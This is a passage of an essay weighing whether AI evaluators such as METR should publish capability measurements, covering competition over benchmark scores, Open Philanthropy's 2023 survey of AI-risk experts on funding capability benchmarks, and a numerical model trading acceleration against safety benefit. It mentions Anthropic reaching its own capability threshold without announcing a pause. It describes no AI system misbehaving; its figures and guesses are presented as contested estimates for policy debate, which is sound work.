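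Under this test, the case for publishing a speed-up ratio is stronger than the case for publishing a method. Rivals can estimate their own speed-up whatever METR does, but an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace would probably not have existed without METR. The test is less informative about investors, who might have invested as much anyway because of AI companies' revenue.

Another suggestion was to publish only the best result on each task without naming the model, so that companies couldn't compete for the top score. The evaluators replied that they already reported only how many agents had completed each task. METR later dropped this kind of anonymity in its time-horizon chart, which names each model. Companies have reportedly competed over the scores.

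### Open Philanthropy's survey

In 2023 Open Philanthropy planned to fund better measurements of language models' abilities. It said almost no existing benchmarks tracked progress towards extreme capabilities, such as hugely speeding up AI research by automating its bottlenecks. Ajeya Cotra, who led the plan, expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits were greater. To guard against the unilateralist's curse, Cotra surveyed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on existential risks from AI for several years, and 30 replied.

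The main question was whether the call for proposals would do good or harm, leaving aside better uses of the money and time. Each answer came with a stated level of confidence.

| Answer | Confidence it expressed | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | "about as confident as I ever get" on disputed questions of AI strategy | 11 |
| "Lean positive" | Less confident than on other such disputes | 14 |
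| "No idea" | About 50%, or swinging wildly around it | 4 |
| "Lean negative" | Less confident than on some other such disputes | 1 |
| "Negative" | "about as confident as I ever get" on disputed questions of AI strategy | 0 |

Of the 30 respondents, 25 were favourable, but more of them leaned that way than were confident. Asked for their first instinct, 16 chose "Yay, I like it!" and 11 said they were torn. Most respondents said their views were largely independent.

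Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. The larger problem is that Cotra chose the people, worked for a major funder of their field, and told them that the benefits outweighed the harm before asking what they thought. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and one critic said that an independent party should have run it. Cotra was married to Christiano, though the evaluation group he oversaw could not apply for the money. The survey is good evidence that there was no widespread opposition among these experts, but it does little to show that they were right.

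The 2023 survey also asked about measuring capabilities in general. Someone who supported funding benchmarks then might still object to publishing how much AI speeds up a company's internal work, or might now think there is too little time left for any later slowdown to help.

Some of the written answers have held up better than the totals. Nate Soares, who chose "No idea", saw no workable plan for responding to the discovery of dangerous capabilities. He feared that tests would create a false sense of security and preferred immediate hard limits on capabilities. In November, Anthropic did the sort of thing he was worried about. It warned investors early in the month that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold, and on November 10 it amended its prospectus to say that it had, without announcing a pause. Habryka leaned positive but thought it depended on the projects. He thought paying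 $5 million to train a frontier model in game environments seemed bad, while smaller training runs costing less than $1 million were probably fine.

### Which numbers would change the answer

Most of the numbers in Christiano's total are still guesses. The table shows where each comes from and what would count against publishing.

| Input | Source of the figure | What would count against publishing |
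|---|---|---|
| Growth in research staff and chips | Rough measurements, about threefold a year | Growth slows, so less time comes back later |
| Research productivity gained per index point | Calculated from uncertain uplift figures, about 7% to 15% | A value that stays above the threshold |
| Value of a later day (v) | Christiano's guess of 2 or more | Safety researchers and governments can't make good use of the time |
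| Benefit of better understanding | Christiano's guess of tens of percent less risk | People learn the facts but don't act on them |
| Acceleration caused by publishing | No good estimate | Months instead of days |

A lower r could eliminate Christiano's margin even if the benefits stay the same. Suppose r is 0.4 and v is 2, so each day of acceleration causes a net loss of 0.2 days. Benefits of 5 to 10 times that loss are worth 1 to 2 days. If r falls to 0, the loss rises to a full day, and publishing still breaks even or does better. If r falls to −0.5, the loss is 2 days, and publishing breaks even at best.

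The size of the acceleration matters at least as much. Suppose a dangerous capability is a year away, any time lost is not recovered later, and every day is equally valuable for safety. If publication brings the capability forward by 10 days, it is worthwhile only if it makes the remaining time about 3% more useful for safety. A few more auditors or a slightly earlier start on safeguards might achieve that. If publication brings the capability forward by three months, the remaining nine months have to be a third more useful, and nothing that governments or developers did in 2026 clearly had that large an effect.
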